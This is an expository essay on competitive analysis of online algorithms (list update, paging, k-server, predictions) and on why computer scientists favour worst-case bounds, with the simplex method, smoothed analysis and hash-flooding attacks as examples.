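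1. Suppose the requested item is in position i in A's list and position j in move-to-front's. Of the j − 1 items ahead of it in move-to-front's list, let x be the number that are behind it in A's list. Each of these forms an inversion with it.
2. The other j − 1 − x items are ahead of it in both lists. Only i − 1 items are ahead of it in A's list, so j − 1 − x ≤ i − 1, which means j − x ≤ i.
3. Moving the item to the front removes x inversions and creates j − 1 − x. The amortized cost is j + (j − 1 − x) − x = 2(j − x) − 1, which is at most 2i − 1.
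4. If A now moves the item forward for free, each place it moves removes another inversion, because the item is already at the front of the other list. A paid swap by A adds at most one inversion, and it costs A 1.

A's cost of finding the item is i, so the amortized cost for move-to-front is always less than twice A's cost. For example, if the item is second in A's list and fifth in move-to-front's, at least three of the four items ahead of it in move-to-front's list form inversions with it. If exactly three do, the search cost is 5, and moving the item to the front removes three inversions and creates one, so the amortized cost is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

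This count leaves out the swaps that move-to-front makes to rearrange the list. Moving an item from position j to the front takes j − 1 swaps, so including them nearly doubles the total, and the factor becomes 4.

Without that charge, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2 for lists of every length. An adversary can always request the item currently last in the rule's list of m items, which takes m steps to reach. Averaged over all possible fixed orders, a request takes (m + 1)/2 steps, so at least one fixed order averages no more than that. The ratio of the two, 2m/(m + 1), approaches 2 as the list gets longer.

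Transpose has no constant competitive factor. Suppose a list has 100 items and the last two are requested alternately, starting with the last. Each request swaps those two items, so the next one requested is always in last place and every search examines all 100 items. Move-to-front brings both items to the front, and from the third request on it examines only 2. Frequency count fails on a different sequence, with many requests for the first item, slightly fewer for the second, and so on. It never changes the order, so requests for items far down the list still require long searches.

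Sleator and Tarjan also claimed, incorrectly, that paid swaps never help an algorithm that knows the future. Reingold and Westbrook published a counterexample in 1996, which López-Ortiz, Renault and Rosén recount in *Paid Exchanges are Worth the Price* (2022). The list is 1, 2, 3 and the requests are 3, 2, 2, 3. Moving item 1 to the back costs 2 and the requests then cost 6, for a total of 8, while free moves alone give at best 9. López-Ortiz and colleagues showed that, on arbitrarily long sequences, the lowest cost using only free moves can be at least 12/11 times the lowest cost with paid swaps. The factor of 2 still holds, since its proof allows A to make paid swaps.

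In practice, move-to-front, which the compression program bzip2 uses, does much better than its worst-case factor of 2. In *On List Update with Locality of Reference*, Albers and Lauer tested it on 91 request sequences from memory accesses and data compression. Its ratios were about 1.2 to 1.3, the lowest of the rules they tested. They left out transpose and frequency count because neither has a constant competitive ratio.

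### The competitive ratio for paging

*Least recently used* (LRU), the paging rule that corresponds to move-to-front, removes the page that has gone longest without a request. *First-in, first-out* (FIFO) removes the page that has been in the fast memory longest. Sleator and Tarjan compared such rules, using a fast memory of k pages, with an optimum that has a fast memory of h pages, where h is at most k. Both LRU and FIFO then have a ratio of k/(k − h + 1), and no deterministic rule has a lower one.

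To prove the lower bound, the adversary first requests k − h + 1 new pages that are in neither memory. Together with the h pages that the optimum held at the start, these make k + 1 pages, so the online algorithm is always missing at least one of them. The adversary requests a missing page at each of the next h − 1 steps, which brings the online algorithm to k faults. The optimum keeps the pages needed for those last h − 1 requests, so it makes only k − h + 1 faults. The adversary can repeat this indefinitely.

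For the upper bound, divide the sequence into stretches in which LRU makes exactly k faults, and let p be the last page requested before a stretch. Every stretch contains requests for at least k different pages other than p. If the faults are on k different pages, none of them p, this is immediate. If LRU faults twice on one page, it must have removed that page in between, which it does only after requests for k other pages. If it faults on p, it must have removed p during the stretch, which also requires requests for k other pages. When the stretch begins, the optimum's memory contains p and at most h − 1 other pages, so the optimum must make at least k − h + 1 faults. A similar argument works for FIFO.

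For k = 100, the ratio is 100 if the optimum also has 100 pages, about 9 if it has 90, and about 1.96 if it has 50. Suppose a program cycles through 101 pages. LRU with 100 pages removes each page just before the program needs it again, so it faults on every request. The optimum faults on one request in 100 with 100 pages, and on 51 in 100 with 50 pages. Doubling the memory can therefore make up for not knowing the future to within a factor of two, but LRU may still fault far more often than the optimum would with the same larger memory.

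Sleator and Tarjan used the word "competitive" only in its everyday sense. Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen (2018) trace the technical term to work published in full as *Competitive snoopy caching* (Karlin, Manasse, Rudolph and colleagues, 1988). The idea of a worst-case ratio for decisions made without full information is older. Albers, in *Ronald Graham*, credits it to Graham's work on scheduling in the 1960s. If each job on a list goes in turn to whichever of two machines is free first, the work takes at most 1.5 times as long as under the best schedule.

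### Locality of reference

A competitive ratio of k does little to help an engineer choose a paging rule. Albers, Favrholdt and Giel (2005), in *On paging with locality of reference*, report a complaint from practitioners that the ratios they see are much smaller than k. In one experimental study, the ratios were no higher than 3. LRU, FIFO and flush-when-full, a crude rule that empties the fast memory when it runs out of room, all have a ratio of k, but LRU does better in practice than the other two.

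Albers and colleagues kept the adversary but limited the sequences it could choose. Real programs have *locality of reference*, which means that they tend to request the same few pages again and again for a while. Let f(n) be the largest number of different pages that any n consecutive requests may include, and let f⁻¹(m) be the length of the shortest run of requests that may include m different pages. For functions f that flatten out as n grows, every deterministic rule has a worst-case fault rate of at least

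(k − 1)/(f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2),

and LRU's long-run fault rate never exceeds this. The adversary still requests a missing page, but must then repeat it until the limit f allows another page. For example, suppose k = 3 and f(n) = ⌈√n⌉, so that three different pages need at least 5 consecutive requests and four need at least 10. The adversary requests one missing page three times and the next five times, and then starts again. This causes two faults in every eight requests, a rate of 1/4.

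If f(n) = ⌈√n⌉, the shortest run with k + 1 different pages has k² + 1 requests, so the bound on the fault rate is (k − 1)/(k² − 1) = 1/(k + 1). Roughgarden's chapter gives the bound as roughly 1/√k, which is much too high. With a fast memory of 10,000 pages, the fault rate is at most about 0.01%, not the 1% that his formula gives. If f(n) = ⌈1 + log₂ n⌉, a fast memory of ten pages keeps the rate below 1.8%. If f(n) = n, there is no locality, and the bound is 100% again.

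The bound separates LRU from FIFO only slightly. For f(n) = ⌈√n⌉ and k = 100, LRU's worst-case fault rate is 0.990%, and FIFO's is between 0.9999% and 1%. The difference that Albers and colleagues measured on real request sequences was also small. Albers and Frascaria (2018) later found a larger gap by describing locality in more detail. For some families of inputs, LRU's competitive ratio stays constant while the guarantee for FIFO approaches k.

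### Randomized paging

Random choices can greatly lower the competitive ratio if the adversary has to fix the sequence without seeing their outcomes. The *marking algorithm* marks each page when the program requests it, and makes room by removing a random unmarked page. If every page in the fast memory is marked when it needs room, it first erases all the marks. Its ratio is at most 2Hₖ, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is close to ln k + 0.58. Young (1991) reports that other researchers had since lowered the upper bound on the best randomized ratio to Hₖ. For k = 100 this is about 5.2, compared with 100 for the best deterministic rule.

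No randomized algorithm can do better, and the proof uses Yao's principle with a distribution that *Time-Optimal k-Server* (2025) describes. There are k + 1 pages, and each request is equally likely to be for any page except the last one requested. At least one of these k pages is missing from the fast memory, so every online algorithm faults at least once in k requests on average. The optimum faults only about once each time the requests cover all k + 1 pages, which takes k · Hₖ requests on average.

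The advantage disappears if the adversary can watch the algorithm's choices, as McIlroy's program does with quicksort, because the adversary can then request a missing page every time.

### The k-server conjecture

Every page fault counts equally, but in many online problems the penalty for serving a request depends on earlier decisions. Manasse, McGeoch and Sleator studied one such problem, the k-server problem, in *Competitive algorithms for on-line problems* (1988). In this problem, k servers, such as repair vans, stand at points with given distances between them. Each request names a point, and one server must go there before the next request arrives. The total penalty is the total distance the servers travel. Paging is the special case in which all distances are equal and the servers' positions are the pages in the fast memory.

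Always sending the nearest van is a bad rule. If requests alternate between two neighboring points, one van may drive back and forth forever while another stands idle far away. Moving the idle van once, so that each point has its own van, would end the driving.

Manasse and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below k in any space with more than k points, and conjectured that a ratio of k is always achievable. *On the k-Server Conjecture* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1995) lowered the best general upper bound from exponential in k to 2k − 1 by analyzing the *work function algorithm*. For each possible arrangement X of the servers, this algorithm computes w(X), the shortest total distance the servers could have traveled to serve all the requests so far and end in X. It then chooses an arrangement that serves the current request and minimizes w(X) plus the distance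 the servers must travel to reach X.

Coester and Koutsoupias (2021) wrote that their latest findings weakened their confidence in the k-server conjecture. In September 2026, Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński proved it in *The k-server conjecture is true*. They showed that the work function algorithm moves its servers at most k times the optimal total distance, plus the sum of the distances between the servers' starting points.

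Like the proof for move-to-front, their proof uses a potential function, but a far more elaborate one. It represents a cost c as the power zᶜ of a symbol z. Multiplying powers adds the costs, and the lowest exponent in a sum is the smallest cost, unless the lowest terms cancel. Ordinary algebra can then reproduce the sums and minimums that define w(X), and each w(X) becomes the lowest exponent in a determinant. The potential comes from the determinants of a larger matrix, and with each request it rises by at least the largest increase in any w(X). The three had designed a potential and proved the case k = 3 without AI. They refined the potential with the help of AI models, and ChatGPT 6 Astra then derived a proof for every k.

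Researchers had conjectured that randomized algorithms could achieve a ratio of order log k in every space, but Bubeck, Coester and Rabani disproved this in 2023 by finding spaces where the ratio is at least of order (log k)². Among guarantees that depend only on k, no known randomized algorithm improves on the deterministic k for general spaces. In a harder version of the problem, each server moves in its own space, and a request names a point in each space, only one of which needs a visit. According to *Tight Bounds for Randomized Generalized k-Server on Uniform Metrics* (2026), no algorithm for three or more servers is known to have a ratio that depends only on k in general spaces.

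### Using predictions without giving up the guarantee

Online algorithms often have a forecast of future requests, such as one based on past use, but trusting it completely is risky. A skier who expects a long season and buys skis on the first day pays ten times the optimum if the skiing stops that evening.

A more careful skier could buy on day 5 if the forecast is for at least ten days of skiing, and on day 19 otherwise. If the forecast is right about whether the season will last ten days, the skier pays at most 1.4 times the optimum, compared with 1.9 times without a forecast. If it is wrong, the skier pays up to 2.8 times the optimum. This happens when the season ends on day 5 after a forecast of a long one (14 instead of 5), or lasts at least 19 days after a forecast of a short one (28 instead of 10). Buying even earlier after a forecast of a long season lowers the worst-case ratio when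 the forecast is right but raises it when the forecast is wrong.

The marking algorithm for paging can use predictions by removing the unmarked page with the farthest predicted next request instead of a random one. The ratio is then at most 2 if the predictions are perfect, and never more than k, because that bound holds for every rule that removes only unmarked pages. In 2018 Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii published a version that switches to random removals when the predictions keep failing, which limits the ratio to order log k however bad the predictions are.

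## Why computer scientists chose guarantees that hold for every input

In June 1970 John Hopcroft of Cornell University came to Stanford for a sabbatical year and began working on network algorithms with Robert Tarjan, then a doctoral student. In *Algorithm Design*, his lecture for the Turing Award that the two shared, Tarjan (1987) recalled that a typical paper on such an algorithm at the time described the algorithm, gave a program and some timings on sample data, and drew conclusions from the timings. The timings often didn't justify the conclusions, because details of the programming could change the running time by a factor of ten.

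Hopcroft and Tarjan wanted a measure to help them choose between methods, and settled on worst-case running time, ignoring constant factors. Edmonds's distinction between polynomial and exponential time was too coarse for this, since it puts an algorithm that takes n steps in the same class as one that takes n³. Knuth's more precise estimates were too hard to work out for complicated algorithms. Hopcroft and Tarjan also considered average-case analysis, but the random networks that were simple enough to analyze did not resemble those in applications.

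The problem they worked on, testing whether a network is planar, shows how misleading such an average can be. A network is planar if one can draw it on paper without links crossing, which matters to circuit designers. A planar network of n points has at most 3n − 6 links (for n ≥ 3), so one with 900 points has at most 2,694. But 900 points form 404,550 pairs, and a random network in which each pair has an even chance of a link has about 202,000 links. A program could count links, stop at the 2,695th and report that the network isn't planar. It would be fast and almost always right on random networks, but no use to a circuit designer, because it couldn't tell which networks with fewer links are planar.

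Hopcroft and Tarjan started from a method that Louis Auslander and Seymour Parter proposed in 1961. It removes a closed loop from the network, which leaves separate pieces. In a drawing, each piece must lie entirely inside or entirely outside the loop, and some pairs of pieces must be on opposite sides. The method tests each piece together with the loop in the same way, then checks whether every piece can go on a suitable side. A 1969 version by Rob Shirey took O(n³) time.

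Reducing this to O(n) meant no stage could take more than linear time. Hopcroft and Tarjan explain in *Efficient Planarity Testing* that even storing the network as a table with an entry for every pair of points would take too long. They instead gave each point a list of its neighbors. For a network with 900 points and 2,694 links, the table has 810,000 entries, while the lists have 5,388 in total. To explore the network, they used depth-first search, which follows links to new points until it gets stuck, then backs up to the last point that still has an unexplored link.

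Tarjan's program tested networks with 900 points and 2,694 links in about 12 seconds, about 80 times faster than any other published claim he could find. A simpler version, which his student Don Woods programmed in half as many lines, handled 7,000 points in 8 seconds on a different computer.

The factor of 80 comes from comparing timings, so by Hopcroft and Tarjan's own standard it is weaker evidence than the O(n) proof. Rubin (1975), at IBM, soon reported a program about twice as fast as Tarjan's, which took about 18 seconds for 3,000 points and 8,994 links. O notation does not show a twofold gain like this. But Rubin found linear time only "for most ordinary cases", while Hopcroft and Tarjan had proved it for every case.

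### What timings can and cannot establish

Someone who timed quicksort on thousands of random lists, always using the first item as the pivot, would not learn from the results how slow it is on a list that is already in order.

Researchers can do much better than the timings of the 1960s. McGeoch (2001), in *Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, points out that programs are far easier to manipulate than natural phenomena such as the weather, and that a researcher could in principle learn everything about how a program behaves. According to *Experimental Algorithmics* (2007), experiments also helped researchers develop models of sorting that include memory delays and predict running times more accurately. The random-access machine model counts any memory access as one step, but on a real computer fetching data can take several orders of magnitude longer than a single instruction. Quicksort's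 speed, for example, depends on when it sorts short stretches of the list, because they may no longer be in fast memory if it leaves them until the end.

Moret and Shapiro, in *Algorithms and Experiments*, call experiments indispensable for assessing heuristics, methods for hard problems that often work well but come with no guarantee. There may be no useful bound to prove for such methods. The results of the sorting experiments apply to other machines because the experiments led to an explanation of the timings, but they cannot rule out that some untested kind of input is slow.

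### Worst-case bounds and proofs of correctness

In 1977 Tarjan compared a worst-case bound to a proof that a program is correct. Programmers used to check their programs by running them on a few examples, but a program that passes ten tests may fail the eleventh, so computer scientists were developing proofs to replace this. Measuring speed on a few examples can likewise miss an input on which the program is slow. A worst-case bound covers every input, so people can rely on it without knowing anything about their inputs. Roughgarden considers this especially useful for general-purpose algorithms such as a programming language's default sorting routine, whose designers cannot know what people will sort.

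A correctness proof loses nothing by covering rare inputs, since a program that is right on every input is also right on the typical one. But a worst-case bound on running time has to hold for the slowest input, so it may be far higher than the time a typical input takes.

### The simplex method

Tarjan gave the simplex method for linear programming as an example of an algorithm whose worst-case bound is overly pessimistic. Linear programming maximizes a quantity such as a factory's profit, subject to limits on things like materials and labor, where the quantity and the limits involve only sums of variables multiplied by constants. The permitted solutions form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a best solution, the simplex method can find one at a corner. The method, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better corners until no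 neighboring corner is better. It routinely solves problems with millions of variables and constraints.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which it takes exponential time. A standard version with three variables, none of which may be negative, is to maximize 100x + 10y + z subject to

- x ≤ 1
- 20x + y ≤ 100
- 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000.

The permitted solutions form a distorted cube. Starting from zero, Dantzig's rule increases x first because x adds the most per unit, even though x can only rise to 1. It goes on to visit all eight corners, where the formula equals 0, 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100, 9,900 and finally 10,000. Increasing z first would have reached the best corner in one step. With d variables, the same pattern takes 2ᵈ − 1 steps. For 50 variables, a computer that makes a million steps a second would need more than 35 years.

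In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear program in polynomial time. It encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and checks the center. If the center violates a constraint, it discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the other half in a smaller ellipsoid. With 1,000 variables, each step reduces the volume by only about 0.05%. Progress is this slow on easy problems as well as hard ones, so the method usually runs much closer to its worst-case time than the simplex method does. Worst-case bounds favor the ellipsoid method, although it is slower in practice. Roughgarden describes this as perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis.

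Later developments were more favorable to worst-case analysis. Interior-point methods, which appeared five years after the ellipsoid method, run in polynomial time in the worst case and are competitive with the simplex method in practice.

### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation of the simplex method's speed in 2001. In their *smoothed analysis*, an adversary picks the input and then small random changes alter it. The measure is

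max over inputs x of size n of E[cost(A, x + random noise of size σ)].

For a linear program, the noise changes each coefficient by a random amount from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, is measured relative to the size of the coefficients. The measure equals the worst-case running time when σ is zero, and is close to an average over random inputs when σ is very large, because the noise then outweighs the adversary's choice.

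Spielman and Teng proved that, by this measure, a version of the simplex method takes time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. The slow inputs are therefore so isolated that a small random change to one usually gives a much easier problem. Their version in effect projects the shape onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow from corner to corner. An adversary can give the shadow exponentially many corners, but this requires precisely chosen coefficients, and with noise the shadow has only polynomially many corners on average.

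Their first bound was polynomial but enormous, roughly m⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰ steps for d variables, m constraints and noise of size σ. In 2025 Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts lowered it to about d^(11/4)(log m)^(7/4)/√σ. If the noise becomes 100 times smaller, the old bound grows by a factor of 10⁶⁰ and the new one by a factor of 10. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no version of the simplex method can have a bound that grows much more slowly as σ shrinks. The simplex method can only move along edges, and even after the noise is added, some shapes with very many sides have corners about 1/√σ edges apart.

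The explanation is still incomplete. These bounds apply to versions of the simplex method designed for the proofs, which differ from those in commercial software. Also, the great majority of coefficients in most large linear programs are zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables, and noise turns every zero into a small nonzero number. The theorems therefore apply to problems near the real ones, and a real problem could in principle be one of the rare slow ones.

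### Combining algorithms

Large algorithms call smaller ones, as the planarity test calls depth-first search. If algorithm A calls algorithm B at most c times, on inputs of size at most s, then the calls take at most c · T(s) steps in total, where T is B's worst-case running time. This bound holds whatever those inputs are. An average-case bound for B applies only if the inputs follow the distribution that the analysis of B assumed.

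A binary search tree, for example, stores items so that everything to the left of an item is smaller and everything to its right is larger. If 1,000 items arrive in random order, finding one takes about 12 comparisons on average. If a program has just sorted them, each goes to the right of the one before, the tree becomes a chain, and finding the last item takes 1,000 comparisons. In 1962 Georgii Adelson-Velskii and Evgenii Landis introduced a tree that rearranges itself after each change to stay balanced. With 1,000 items it never has more than 14 levels. Tarjan acknowledged in his lecture that balanced trees need extra storage and complicated code, and that a tree that is never rebalanced is faster in practice if the program uses all the items about equally often.

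Average-case analysis can be difficult even when items arrive at random. Tarjan warned in 1977 that even a fairly simple algorithm may "rapidly destroy the independence" between parts of the data. This happens in search trees when a program deletes items as well as inserting them, because the possible tree shapes then have different probabilities than they would after insertions alone. Arne Jonassen and Knuth showed in 1978 that finding the average behavior then takes surprisingly difficult mathematics, even for a tree that never contains more than three items.

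A bound on a randomized algorithm's expected time avoids this problem because it holds for every input. One can therefore add up the bounds for successive calls, as long as each call makes fresh random choices.

But multiplying worst-case bounds can give a total that is much too high. The simpler planarity test keeps track of the possible drawings in a data structure called a pile of twin stacks. A single operation on it can take time proportional to n, so multiplying gives a bound of order n² for n operations, although they always take O(n) time. This led Tarjan to doubt that the worst-case time of a single operation was the right measure for data structures, and he recommended amortized time instead. He made an exception for real-time systems, in which every operation has to be fast. An amortized bound still holds for every sequence of operations, so it keeps the guarantee for the algorithm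 as a whole.

### Knuth's average-case analysis

Knuth, Tarjan's course adviser at Stanford, used a great deal of average-case analysis in the third volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* (1973), which covers sorting and searching. Tarjan conceded in 1977 that for these problems average-case analysis is "almost always more realistic" than worst-case analysis.

Quicksort with the first item as pivot makes as many comparisons as insertion sort in the worst case but far fewer on average, so programmers prefer quicksort for long lists.

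Sorting suits average-case analysis unusually well. A comparison sort depends only on the relative order of the items, so one analysis of random orders covers names, dates and prices alike. A program can also make the order random by shuffling the list before sorting it, which turns the average over random orders into an expected time for every list. Nothing similar works for testing whether a network is planar, because randomly renumbering its points doesn't change the number of links or the loops. Tarjan departed from Knuth's approach partly because he was working on different problems.

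Even for sorting algorithms, average running times can be hard to determine. Heapsort dates from 1964 and has a simple proof that its worst case is of order n log n, but Russel Schaffer and Robert Sedgewick did not publish an analysis of its average case until 1993. An average also does not rule out a very rare but very bad input, as Tarjan mentioned.

### Hostile inputs

An input that rarely occurs by chance can become common if someone sends it deliberately. Many programs store data in a hash table, which uses a formula to assign each item to one of many buckets. If the items spread evenly, the program can find any of them almost immediately. But if someone sends 100,000 items that all go into the same bucket, and the program compares each new item with all those already there, it makes almost five billion comparisons.

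In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used this to attack real software. They knew the formulas, so they could choose items that would share a bucket. One target was Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of intrusion. They sent data to a dedicated Bro server more slowly than a typical dial-up modem would, and after six minutes the server was using all its processor time and dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

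Programmers can guard against such attacks by having the program pick its formula at random from a suitable family and keep the choice secret. Larry Carter and Mark Wegman had shown in the 1970s that the expected time per operation is then constant for any set of items chosen without knowledge of the formula. The guarantee no longer applies if attackers can learn the formula, perhaps by timing the program's responses, just as random pivots fail against McIlroy's quicksort adversary.

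Roughgarden accepts that in security it makes sense to assume an adversary chooses the input, but in other settings he calls this a "rather paranoid and incoherent" way to think about a problem. A company's payroll data, for example, isn't arranged to slow down the program that processes it. Assuming an adversary can also hide an algorithm's strengths. Plain worst-case analysis rates the caching policies LRU and FIFO equally, although LRU takes advantage of real programs' tendency to reuse recently accessed data.

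But it is hard to tell which programs need protection from attackers, because a sorting routine or hash table written for trusted data may later end up in a web server that takes data from strangers. In 2011, eight years after Crosby and Wallach's attacks, Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that similar attacks still worked against PHP, Java, Python and other widely used languages. Some bad inputs are also simple enough to occur without an attacker. Lists that are already in order are common, and they make a carelessly written quicksort slow. Linear programs like Klee and Minty's, which make the simplex method slow, are uncommon, so the worst case is a more serious concern for such a quicksort than for the simplex method.

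### Ease of proof and usefulness

Hopcroft and Tarjan also chose the worst case because they expected to be able to prove interesting results about it. This is a reason for researchers to study it, but it doesn't make the results relevant to anyone else. Moret, in *Towards a Discipline of Experimental Algorithmics*, complains that little of 30 years' progress in algorithm design had reached practice, even in academic laboratories. Many of the new algorithms had large constant factors, and Moret wanted researchers to treat implementation as one of their main standards of value again. For example, a series of algorithms for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network lowered the growth rate of the running time slightly, but their extra bookkeeping took more time than this saved on networks of reasonable size.

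Tarjan answered that the methods matter more to practitioners than the individual algorithms. Theoretical problems are usually simplified versions of real ones, so an algorithm that solves a theoretical problem may be of little direct use, but its methods can work elsewhere. Depth-first search became a standard tool for network problems, and the pile of twin stacks proved useful in sorting.

Roughgarden judges worst-case analysis separately as a way to predict speed, to rank algorithms and to find new ones. It predicts speed well only when an algorithm takes about the same time on all inputs of a given size, as merge sort does. Its rankings are good for many basic problems and bad for others, including linear programming. He rates it highest as a way to find new algorithms, because efforts to improve worst-case bounds have produced thousands, many useful in practice. He also warns that undergraduate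 courses concentrate on its successes, which can lead students to overestimate how widely it works.

Researchers have also improved algorithms by pursuing goals other than better worst-case bounds. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes Martin Grötschel's estimate that a production-planning problem solved in about a minute in 2003 would have taken 82 years in 1988. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better linear programming algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The estimate rests on a single benchmark problem, but it measures the speed that users experience, which a worst-case bound for the simplex method does not.
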